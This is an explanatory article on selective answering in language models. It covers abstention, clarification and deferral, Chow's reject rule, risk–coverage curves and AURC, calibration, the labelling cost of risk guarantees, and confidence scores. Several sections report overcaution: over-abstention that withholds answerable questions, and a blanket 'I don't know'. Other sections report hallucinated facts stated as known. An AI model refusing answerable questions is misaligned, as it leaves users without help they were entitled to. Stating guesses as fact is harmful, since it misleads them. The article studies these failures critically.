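# The compute cost of honest answering: abstention, clarification and deferral in language models

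## What is selective answering, and what does it have to do with honesty?

Selective answering, which researchers study as selective prediction, means letting a system decline some questions so that it makes fewer mistakes on the ones it answers. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can generate a fluent reply to almost any question, including those whose answers they never learned. Researchers call a confident false reply a hallucination.

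OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. The chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. A system asked for a little-known person's birthday can respond in four ways. It can answer by naming a date. It can abstain, which means giving no definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know". It can ask for clarification if the user has left something out. Or it can defer by passing the question to a larger model or to a person.

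A clarifying question helps only when the user has the missing information. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) distinguishes underspecified questions, which become answerable with more context, from unanswerable ones, which no added context would settle. If two people are named Adam Kalai, it makes sense to ask which one the user means. But if the model never learned the date the user wants, asking only wastes time, and it makes more sense to abstain or defer.

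Abstaining can prevent many errors. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, with two percentage points fewer correct answers. Its coverage, the share of questions it answered, was 48%. It was still wrong on about 54% of those, a share called its selective risk.

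### What honesty means here

Honesty here means that a model doesn't present as known something it has reason to doubt. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, as when a model gives an incorrect date and nothing available to it pointed to a mistake. If the model guesses and states the guess as fact, the answer is dishonest even if it happens to be right, but it would be honest if the model said it was guessing. A model can be dishonest in this sense without intending to deceive.

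AI companies ask for more than this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also covers hidden agendas and manipulation. It asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) adds that a model should point out when a question is invalid and not make up an answer.

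The "nor less" in Anthropic's rule matters because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never overclaim, and so would pass the narrow test, but it would misstate its confidence on every question it could have answered. "I don't know" can also be false. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer tells a chatbot named Fred to say that it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marks the reply "I'm not sure" as compliant, even though the developer's instruction included that information. Counting such replies shows how often a system abstains, but not whether it abstains for the right reason.

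That count should also exclude safety refusals. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer and gives three grounds, any one of which is enough: nobody could answer the query as posed, the model is not confident enough in its reply, or the query or reply conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. Only the first two concern uncertainty, since a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison precisely because its explanation would be correct. More computation would not make that request less dangerous, though it can settle whether a birthday is right. Below, "abstention" means declining to answer because of uncertainty.

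### Three ways to state a falsehood

A system that states a wrong birthday may have had no usable sign of its error, had one but answered anyway, or been able to get one by using more compute. These cases have different remedies, which require different amounts of compute.

Errors with no usable sign are the hardest to deal with. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by the signals that could have exposed them. One signal is agreement among the model's answers when it is asked the same question five times. Another is token probability, the probability that the model assigned to the words it produced. Some errors pass both checks because the model repeats the same wrong answer and assigns it a high probability. Chauhan calls these errors entrenched and argues that only a judge, a separate model with different training that reviews the answer, can catch them.

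Even judges failed on a set of 500 unanswerable questions. Chauhan measured how well each kind of signal picked out the bad replies to these questions, using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more doubtful than a randomly chosen acceptable reply. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best signal of each kind had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59 on all three models tested, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. These models are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

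In other cases the sign exists and the model answers regardless. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at ten open models just before each produced its first word. At that moment the model has a score for every possible next token, that is, for every word or piece of a word it could begin with. The researchers separated the tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", from all the others, and computed a margin:

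$$\Delta = (\text{highest score among answering tokens}) - (\text{highest score among abstaining tokens})$$

A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

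In some of that 27% of cases, the warning may have been faint, since an AUROC of 0.81 leaves plenty of overlap. Better evidence that the models overrode a warning comes from a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the activity of a few of the model's internal components, typically about 5%. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, with far fewer needless abstentions. So the models contained usable information that did not reach their output. The researchers attribute this to timing, because components in earlier layers push the model towards answering, and later components that push it towards abstaining are often too weak to reverse this. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a similar finding about tools such as search. Researchers could read from a model's internal states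 whether it needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, but the model often failed to act on this information.

Chauhan also trained a classifier on a model's internal states, but it did no better than chance on the final layer, though an intermediate layer kept a weak signal. The different tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier had to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, whereas Chauhan used only unanswerable questions and had the classifier separate bad replies from acceptable ones, which is probably harder.

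Kalai's birthday illustrates the remaining failure, where a sign of the error was available but took extra compute to find. One date looked like an answer, but two more queries returned two other dates, which showed that the model was guessing. Chauhan calls such errors drift. Token probability misses them because the model is confident each time, even though its answer changes from one run to the next.

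Whether an error has no usable sign or only one that nobody checked for therefore depends on the budget. A developer who only repeats the question will see no sign of an entrenched error, but one who runs an independent judge may see one. This also complicates the definition of honesty. A single run that produces a confident date arguably gives the model no reason for doubt, but the company that chose to run it only once, knowing that such errors are common, does have a reason. For this failure, it makes more sense to judge the honesty of the whole system, including whoever set its budget, than that of the model alone.

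OpenAI argues that the compute budget need not be large, because being calibrated, with stated confidence that matches how often the model is right, takes much less computation than being accurate. In its example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example supports the claim for questions wholly outside what a model has learned. A question about the birthday of a researcher whose name appears occasionally in the training text is more like the second case, and how much computation the estimate takes in such cases is still an open question.

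### Tokens, samples and the unit cost *c*

Providers charge developers by the token for inference, the running of a finished model. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it generates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable public model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Smaller models are far cheaper. The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

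Let *c* be the cost of one plain answer: the model reads the question once and replies once, with no reasoning beforehand, no tools and no checking. If $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token, then

$$c = p_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the birthday question, with the developer's instructions, takes 100 input tokens and the reply takes 50. On Claude Fable 5.2, the input costs $0.0008 and the output $0.002, so *c* is $0.0028. The same exchange costs $0.0035 on GPT-6 Astra, about 44 times the $0.00008 it costs on Luna. Counting in *c* lets us compare methods without recalculating whenever prices change. *c* measures what a developer pays, which may differ from what the provider spends on computation.

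Two things commonly raise the compute used above *c*. The first is running the model more than once on the same question. A model usually picks each token partly at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so its answers can differ between runs. Each complete run is called a sample, and ten samples take about 10*c* of compute.

Many current models generate a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, explains that the trace is hidden but billed as output, and can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning. Anthropic also reports to developers how many output tokens were used for reasoning, as described in *Extended thinking*.

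Developers can turn reasoning up or down with an effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude almost always reasons at the default level, but at low effort it skips reasoning on simple tasks, which may include simple factual questions. A question about someone's birthday is risky because the fact is rare, yet it is worded like any other simple factual question.

### Where the costs arise

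The table shows the cost of some common additions to a plain answer, using the Fable 5.2 example. The wages and price per label are illustrative assumptions.

| Addition | What it involves | Added cost | In units of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra samples | Nine more runs | $0.025 | 9 |
| Verifier | A second call reads 150 tokens and returns a 10-token verdict | $0.0016 | 0.6 |
| Longer reasoning | 1,024 reasoning tokens | $0.041 | 15 |
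| Web search | One search, one page of 2,500 tokens | $0.030 | 11 |
| User's time | One minute at $30 an hour | $0.50 | 180 |
| Expert's time | Five minutes at $120 an hour | $10 | 3,600 |
| Labelled data | 500 labels at $0.50, spread over 100,000 questions | $0.0025 | 0.9 |

Machine checks cost much more than a plain answer but much less than a minute of a person's time. At a million such questions a day, a provider would pay $2,800 for plain answers and $28,000 for ten samples per question, but it doesn't pay for the user's time. Anthropic halves its token prices for requests that can wait, but this discount is of little use in live chat, where the user is waiting for the answer.

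The labels in the last row are for setting a threshold. Most methods give each answer a confidence score, which ranks it by how likely it is to be right, and the system withholds answers that score below the threshold. To choose the threshold sensibly, someone first has to label a batch of past answers right or wrong. Chauhan fitted thresholds on 500 graded answers for each pairing of model and question set, or 6,000 across twelve pairings. The grading work per question is small if the threshold stays in use for a long time, but it grows if the developer changes models every few months and has to grade a new batch each time.

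The table leaves out the useful answers that a cautious system withholds. Wen and colleagues call this over-abstention, and cite several studies in which training a model to abstain also made it refuse questions it should have answered. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. How much this matters depends on what the user does next. Someone who gets "I don't know" and then takes a minute to find the date has spent time worth about 180*c*, roughly twelve times the cost of the reasoning that might have let the system answer.

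## How do coverage and risk trade off?

A system that can withhold answers needs a rule for when to withhold them. The standard rule goes back to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which studied how a machine should read printed characters when some are too worn to make out. Chow assigned a loss to the consequences of each decision and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) later worked out how the error rate changes as a system rejects more of its inputs.

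### Chow's rule

Call the price of an error *E* and the price of an abstention *A*, and suppose that a right answer costs the user nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, while withholding it costs *A*. Answering is cheaper when

$$(1-p)E < A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{A}{E}$$

A user who asks for a birthday and gets no answer would have to spend a minute, worth $0.50, finding it elsewhere. If acting on a wrong date would cost that user $5, *A*/*E* is 0.1, and the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the mistake would cost $50, the threshold rises to 99%. When an error costs no more than an abstention, the system should always guess, as it should on a benchmark that gives no points for either. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which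 the cost of abstention varies by question. A chatbot could use it to answer at lower confidence when the user has nowhere else to look.

Chow's rule depends on an accurate *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A developer whose model is overconfident about dates but not capital cities could likewise set a stricter threshold for dates, though setting each threshold would require labelled answers for that type of question.

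Often nobody can quantify *E*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a needless handover is compared with a mistake. They set a limit on selective risk instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three goals: minimising expected loss, maximising coverage with selective risk below a target, and minimising selective risk with coverage above a target. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, answering questions whose chance of error is below some cut-off. Questions exactly on the cut-off may need a random choice.

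The cut-off differs from the risk target, and a risk target can let through answers that are very likely to be wrong. Suppose that 90% of a system's answers each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the other 10% each have a 90% chance. Releasing all of them gives a selective risk of 9.9%, so a system built to maximise coverage with risk below 10% would do so. Users would then get the bad answers worded just like the good ones. Under Chow's rule, releasing the bad answers makes sense only if an abstention is more than 90% as bad as an error, which a developer who chose a 10% target probably did not intend.

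### The risk–coverage curve

Most researchers use the definitions of El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, who describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor *f* maps a question to an answer, and the selection function *g* gives the probability that the system releases this answer. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The coverage Φ and the selective risk *R* are then

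$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi}$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the questions *X* that the system will face and their right answers *Y*. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a selection function that equals 1 when the confidence score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and moving the threshold from strict to lax traces the risk–coverage curve.

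Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. When we rank its answers from most to least confident, the errors are at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10. The last column shows what the risk would be if the model had ranked all six right answers first.

| Answers released | Last one released | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
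| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 8 | right | 80% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The best row depends on how heavily errors are penalized relative to abstentions. If an error carries five times the penalty of an abstention, releasing three answers gives the lowest total penalty, 7*A* for the seven abstentions, compared with 9*A* for releasing six answers and 20*A* for releasing all ten. If an error carries only twice the penalty, releasing six or eight answers gives the lowest total, 6*A*.

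The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of the selective-risk column:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and $R_k$ is the share of errors among the *k* most confident. The AURC of the ten answers is about 0.189. The ideal ranking has an AURC of 0.113, so the excess is 0.076. A random ranking would average 0.4, since its expected risk is 40% at every coverage.

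Even the ideal ranking can't avoid errors at full coverage, because four of the model's answers are wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy when it answers everything, the ideal risk is zero up to a coverage of *a* and 1 − *a*/Φ at any higher coverage Φ. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right. At the newer model's coverage of 48%, even the ideal ranking would have left about half of o4-mini's answers wrong, which is not much better than the newer model's 54%.

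A developer might instead want a system that is never wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this case under the favourable assumptions that the data has no noise and that one of the rules the system considers is perfect. If the system considers finitely many rules, it can avoid all errors by answering only when every rule that fits its training examples gives the same answer. With enough examples, it still answers most questions. With infinitely many rules, they found cases where the system can avoid all errors only by refusing every question, even for simple linear classifiers. So a developer who wants any answers generally has to accept some risk.

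### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can become better calibrated without ranking the answers any better. Suppose the model gave its ten answers scores of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90. The average score is 0.945, but only 60% of the answers are right. Subtracting 0.345 from every score lowers the average to 0.60 and removes the overall overconfidence. The errors are still at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the AURC is still 0.189. Any other rescaling that preserves the order of the answers also leaves the AURC unchanged.

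A model can also be well calibrated without ranking its answers at all. If six of ten answers are right, a model that scores all ten 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help decide which answers to withhold. A model that scores every right answer 0.2 and every wrong one 0.1 is badly calibrated but ranks them perfectly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this difference matters in training. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, they rewarded a language model according to how its answers affected AURC, which produced a better risk–coverage trade-off than rewarding accuracy alone or accuracy and calibration together.

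Calibration still matters for choosing a point on the curve. If the penalty for an error is five times the penalty for an abstention, Chow's threshold is 0.8. The overconfident model would release all ten answers, for a total penalty of 20*A*. After the subtraction, its scores run from 0.645 down to 0.555, so it would withhold all ten, for a penalty of 10*A*. The subtraction halves the penalty without changing the curve, but releasing only the top three answers would reduce it further, to 7*A*.

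Accurate probabilities can also let a developer estimate a system's error rate without grading its answers. Chow's 1970 paper shows that the error rate of an optimal system follows directly from how often it rejects inputs at each threshold. If the system loosens its threshold slightly, the extra answers it gives have a chance of error equal to the threshold, and adding up these expected errors gives the error rate. A developer who doesn't trust the model's probabilities has to pay for grading instead.

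Some calibration methods change the ranking of answers, and these changes don't always improve it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) discusses several such methods. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, can reorder answers to different questions, but the effect is usually small. Histogram binning replaces each group of similar scores with a single value, so the system can no longer rank answers within a group and has to choose among them at random.

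### AURC and its rivals

AURC counts confident errors much more heavily than doubtful ones, because an error at rank *k* raises the risk in every row from *k* onwards. It adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to the total. With ten answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and one at rank 10 adds 0.010, about 29 times less. In the example, the error at rank 4 accounts for more than half of the AURC.

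*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weighting is excessive. It can make a better ranking look worse. Suppose two models each get four of ten answers wrong. When the answers are ranked from most to least confident, the first model's errors are at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10, and the second's are at ranks 5 to 8. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the first model ranks the wrong answer higher in six and the second in eight, so the first has the better AUROC (0.75 against 0.67). Yet its AURC is much worse (0.358 against 0.231).

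Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers given by the number of questions asked, rather than the number answered. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, is the average risk that a question leads to an undetected error. The first model does better on this measure, with 0.16 against 0.18. In tests of 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the data sets.

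The better denominator depends on whose risk is being measured. Someone who has received an answer wants to know what share of released answers are wrong, which is the selective risk. A company counting complaints per thousand questions may prefer the share of all questions that were answered wrongly. The heavy weight on confident errors is easier to defend for a developer who plans to release only a few answers, since those errors pass even strict thresholds.

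Other alternatives adjust for accuracy. AUROC ignores how many answers are right overall, so it can't by itself identify the better system. Traub and colleagues cite studies showing that the excess AURC, which was meant to isolate ranking quality, still depends on accuracy. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) uses a version that puts a random ranking at one end of a scale and an ideal ranking at the other. On that scale, the ranking of the ten answers achieves 74% of the possible improvement over a random one.

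None of these figures reflects how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the same AURC, even if one makes its most serious errors with more confidence. For example, if one of the errors at ranks 4 and 7 is a wrong drug dose and the other is a misspelt street name, the AURC is 0.189 regardless of which one the model is more confident about. The paper also proves that AURC and an area computed from error severity can rank two systems in opposite orders.

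An average over all coverages can mislead a developer who will use only one. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected risk for someone who picks a coverage at random. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment in which a method did best at coverages of 50–70% but worse at 80%. Its area under the curve was favourable, but it would have been the wrong choice for a developer working at 80%.

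Published AURC figures may not be comparable either. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a result for a yes-or-no flag that marks whether a model's uncertainty moves steadily in one direction as it reasons. In the original study, the flag put 221 of 300 reasoning traces in one group and left the other 79 tied. It was unclear whether the reported area covered the whole curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage, where the ties begin. The reproduction computed both areas, and the flag didn't beat all the low-compute alternatives on either one across the models and tests tried. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles ties by averaging over random orders, so the result doesn't depend on how the data was sorted.

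For someone who knows their coverage, the risk at that coverage is more useful than any area under a risk-coverage curve. For someone who knows their penalties for errors and abstentions, the total penalty is more useful. Areas make more sense for researchers who are comparing confidence scores without knowing how people will use them.

### Why real curves miss the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot list what can separate a real curve from the ideal one. If Δ(Φ) is the difference in accuracy between the two at coverage Φ, measured on a finite test set, then with high probability

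$$\Delta(\Phi) \le \varepsilon_{\text{ambiguity}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ranking}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

Ambiguity is uncertainty that no model could remove. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chemistry, where molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements can produce almost identical measurements. The model term covers errors that a better model would have avoided. Ranking error comes from confidence scores that put wrong answers above right ones. The sample term reflects chance in a limited test set, and the last term covers imperfect training and questions that differ from the training data.

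Jürgens and colleagues also found that ranking is often poor because the score measures the wrong thing. Their system predicts a molecule's features and then uses them to pick the molecule from a list. Uncertainty about the features poorly predicted whether the system picked the right molecule, and uncertainty about the choice itself worked better.

Most of Rabanser and Papernot's experiments used images, but they also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. They conclude that greater capacity narrows the gap.

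The larger model answered more questions correctly, but its confidence was only about as good as the smaller model's at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a large test, a random ranking has an excess AURC of −*a* ln *a*, the area between a flat line at 1 − *a* and the ideal curve. This is 0.308 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger. The smaller model's actual excess was 35% of its random-ranking value, and the larger model's was 37%. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, both were about 35%.

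Ambiguity seemed to make the smaller model much worse at ranking its answers by confidence. Its excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ranking's excess AURC is at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence was of little use on the noisiest questions. But Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well humans and language models agreed on them, so some of the "noisy" questions may have been hard rather than ambiguous. The difference matters because more computation could help with a hard question but not with one that has no settled answer.

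Temperature scaling improved the smaller Gemma model's calibration but did not change the gap. Combining five separately fine-tuned copies improved both. If all five copies answer every question, this takes about 5*c* of compute per answer, plus the extra training.

Before doing this, a developer can test whether the ranking has room to improve. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second model to predict, from a network's internal features, whether its answer was wrong. If the second model does better than the network's own confidence, the network contains information that its confidence score doesn't capture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the second model did much better than an ordinary network's confidence but offered little improvement over a five-network ensemble's. Nguyen and colleagues found that a classifier could choose between answering and abstaining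 better than the language model itself, which also suggests room for improvement.

### Guarantees and what they cost in labels

A risk-coverage curve measured on past questions is only an estimate. Jürgens and colleagues note that a threshold that just meets a risk target on held-out data may miss it on new data, because the model may have made fewer errors on the held-out sample by chance. A guarantee limits the probability of choosing a threshold that misses the target for this reason.

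Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with a batch of labelled answers, ranked by confidence. It tries a threshold near the middle, counts the errors among the answers above it, and computes an upper limit on the true risk. If the limit is below the target, the next threshold is looser, and otherwise it is stricter. With *n* answers above the threshold and *k* errors among them, the limit *b* is the solution of

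$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

where δ is the accepted probability that the true risk is higher than *b*. In other words, if the true risk were *b*, a sample with so few errors would turn up with probability δ. Trying several thresholds gives luck several chances, so the method divides δ by the number of tries.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and set δ to 0.1%. With a risk target of 1%, coverage was 79% and the measured risk on new photographs was 0.92%. ImageNet was harder. Even with a looser target of 2% and about 25,000 labelled photographs, the better of two networks reached only 26% coverage.

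The smallest number of labels that can support a guarantee comes from the case with no errors, where the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ. To certify a risk below 1% with 95% confidence, *n* must be at least

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

so it takes 299 independently drawn accepted answers without one error. A single error raises this to 473, and two raise it to 628. Chauhan's batches of 500 graded answers would be too small for a system that withheld half of them.

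Certifying a lower risk takes many more answers, while raising the confidence takes relatively few more. At 95% confidence and with no errors, a 5% limit takes 59 answers, a 1% limit takes 299 and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. Raising the confidence to 99.9% at the 1% limit increases the minimum from 299 to 688. Meeting these minimums takes luck, since a system with a true risk of 0.5% would get through 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time. The minimums also assume a threshold fixed in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method tries ten thresholds on a batch of 1,000 answers, which raises the minimum from 299 to 528.

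Nearly all of the cost is grading. At 48% coverage, it takes about 620 questions to get 299 released answers, and running them on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost less than $2. Grading the released answers at $0.50 each costs about $150, or half of *c* per question if the threshold lasts for 100,000 questions. If an expert spends five minutes on each answer, at $10 per answer, grading costs $2,990, or about 11*c* per question, slightly more than nine extra samples would cost.

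Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models. Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, use the same exact limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, and a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$b = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's limit is quicker to compute than the exact binomial limit but looser. Certifying a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence would take 14,979 error-free answers, about fifty times as many as with the binomial limit, so the faster calculation is little reason to use it at low risk targets.

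Wang and colleagues compared their method, COIN, with conformal alignment, using five language models on each of two question sets. Conformal alignment compares each new answer with the whole labelled set before deciding whether to release it. COIN computes one threshold beforehand, so it adds almost no compute per answer. It also released more of the right answers. With Qwen-2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a risk target of 15%, it released 85% of them, compared with 49% for conformal alignment. Other conformal methods return a set of answers that is likely to contain an acceptable one, but the set usually contains wrong ones too, so it's less useful to someone who needs a single answer.

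When both use the same labels, the Hoeffding version can't keep more right answers than the exact version, because its looser limit never allows a more lenient threshold. It often seemed to do so on CommonsenseQA, probably because the study scored a trial as zero whenever the measured error exceeded the target. The exact version stays closer to the target and so exceeds it more often.

With fewer labels, the method sets a stricter threshold, which lowers error but also withholds more right answers. On TriviaQA with a 15% target, measured error was 12.6% when half of the data went to setting the threshold and 10.2% when only a tenth did. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested a similar method on seven language models and found that it kept risk under control. Their guarantee applies only if some threshold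 passes the test, and there may be no such threshold if there are too few labels or the confidence score is poor.

Wang and colleagues also don't divide δ among the thresholds they try. They justify this by arguing that the true risk normally rises as the threshold loosens. Chauhan's entrenched errors, which a model repeats with high confidence, could break this pattern by making risk highest among the most confident answers.

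### When the questions change

Some of these guarantees assume that the labelled and future questions are independent draws from the same source. Others need only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled and future questions together would not change the probabilities. Both assumptions fail when the future questions come from a different source.

Suppose 95% of a system's released answers are to common questions and 0.5% of these are wrong, while the other 5% are to rare questions and 8% of these are wrong. The overall risk is just under 0.9%, so with enough labels the system could pass a test with a 1% risk limit. If rare questions then grow to 20% of the released answers, the risk rises to 2%, even though the model and threshold are the same. People who asked rare questions faced an 8% risk even before this change, which the guarantee allowed because it covered only the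 average.

Confidence scores can also become less reliable when inputs differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to the ideal curve widened as they corrupted images more severely. The gap was also a problem for a cancer detector on images from a hospital it hadn't trained on. Khallaf and Sharoff trained a language classifier to separate simple from complex sentences. Its combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.83 on familiar material to 0.68 on text from online encyclopedias. Confidence from a single run became less reliable, while confidence from repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off held up better. Geifman and El-Yaniv had found the opposite on ImageNet, where at 60% coverage the single run gave 10% error and the repeated runs more than 20%. Repeated runs take more compute, and a developer can't assume they will rank answers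 better without testing them on the questions at hand.

The independence assumption can fail even if the mix of questions stays the same. A set of 299 questions that rewords the same 30 facts is closer to 30 independent draws than to 299, and 30 error-free answers can only certify that the risk is below about 10%. The guarantee applies only to errors as the grader defines them. For TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference answer passed a threshold of 0.7, so an answer with the wrong date but otherwise similar wording might be counted as right.

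A developer cannot tell from the guarantee alone when its assumptions have failed, and so has to keep grading random samples of released answers for as long as the system is in use.

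## How well can a model abstain at no extra cost per answer?

Applying a threshold requires a confidence score, and the scores that take the least compute come from the same run that produced the answer. They can be based on the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, a confidence level it states in words, or its internal activations. All three keep the compute per answer close to 1*c*, though a developer may need labelled data or training beforehand.

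### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the average negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ln p_t$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the *t*-th one. A low score means high confidence. If a model gives a birthday in four tokens, three with a probability of 0.9 and one, the month, with a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.48. If it puts the same date in a twenty-token sentence, and the other nineteen tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the score drops to 0.18, although the date is no more likely to be right. Conversely, a model that might write either "7 March" or "March 7" splits its probability between them, which makes it look less confident about the date than it is.

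Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, deal with the dilution by looking at the most uncertain token as well as the average. For each token they compute the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and rises as it spreads out. They then collect the entropies from a batch of right answers. If $F_0(h)$ is the share of tokens in that batch with an entropy of at most *h*, the score for a new answer is

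$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(h_{\text{mean}})\,F_0(h_{\text{max}})}$$

A score near 1 means that both the average and the peak are high compared with those of correct answers. Across ten models and eight question sets, this score beat the other methods that use only the token probabilities from a single run. Villani and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between it and methods that sample several answers, though this doesn't show that it is equally good. Their theoretical guarantees are stronger for longer answers, so they are weakest for short ones such as a name or a date.

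Building the batch of right answers requires grading. Villani and colleagues also offer a version that skips the grading and uses every answer, which works if few are wrong. That version would not suit o4-mini on SimpleQA, where most of its replies were wrong.

### Confidence in words

A developer can also ask the model to add its confidence, as a percentage, to its answer. Five more output tokens would cost about 0.07*c* on Claude Fable 5.2, and the method works even if the provider returns only the text.

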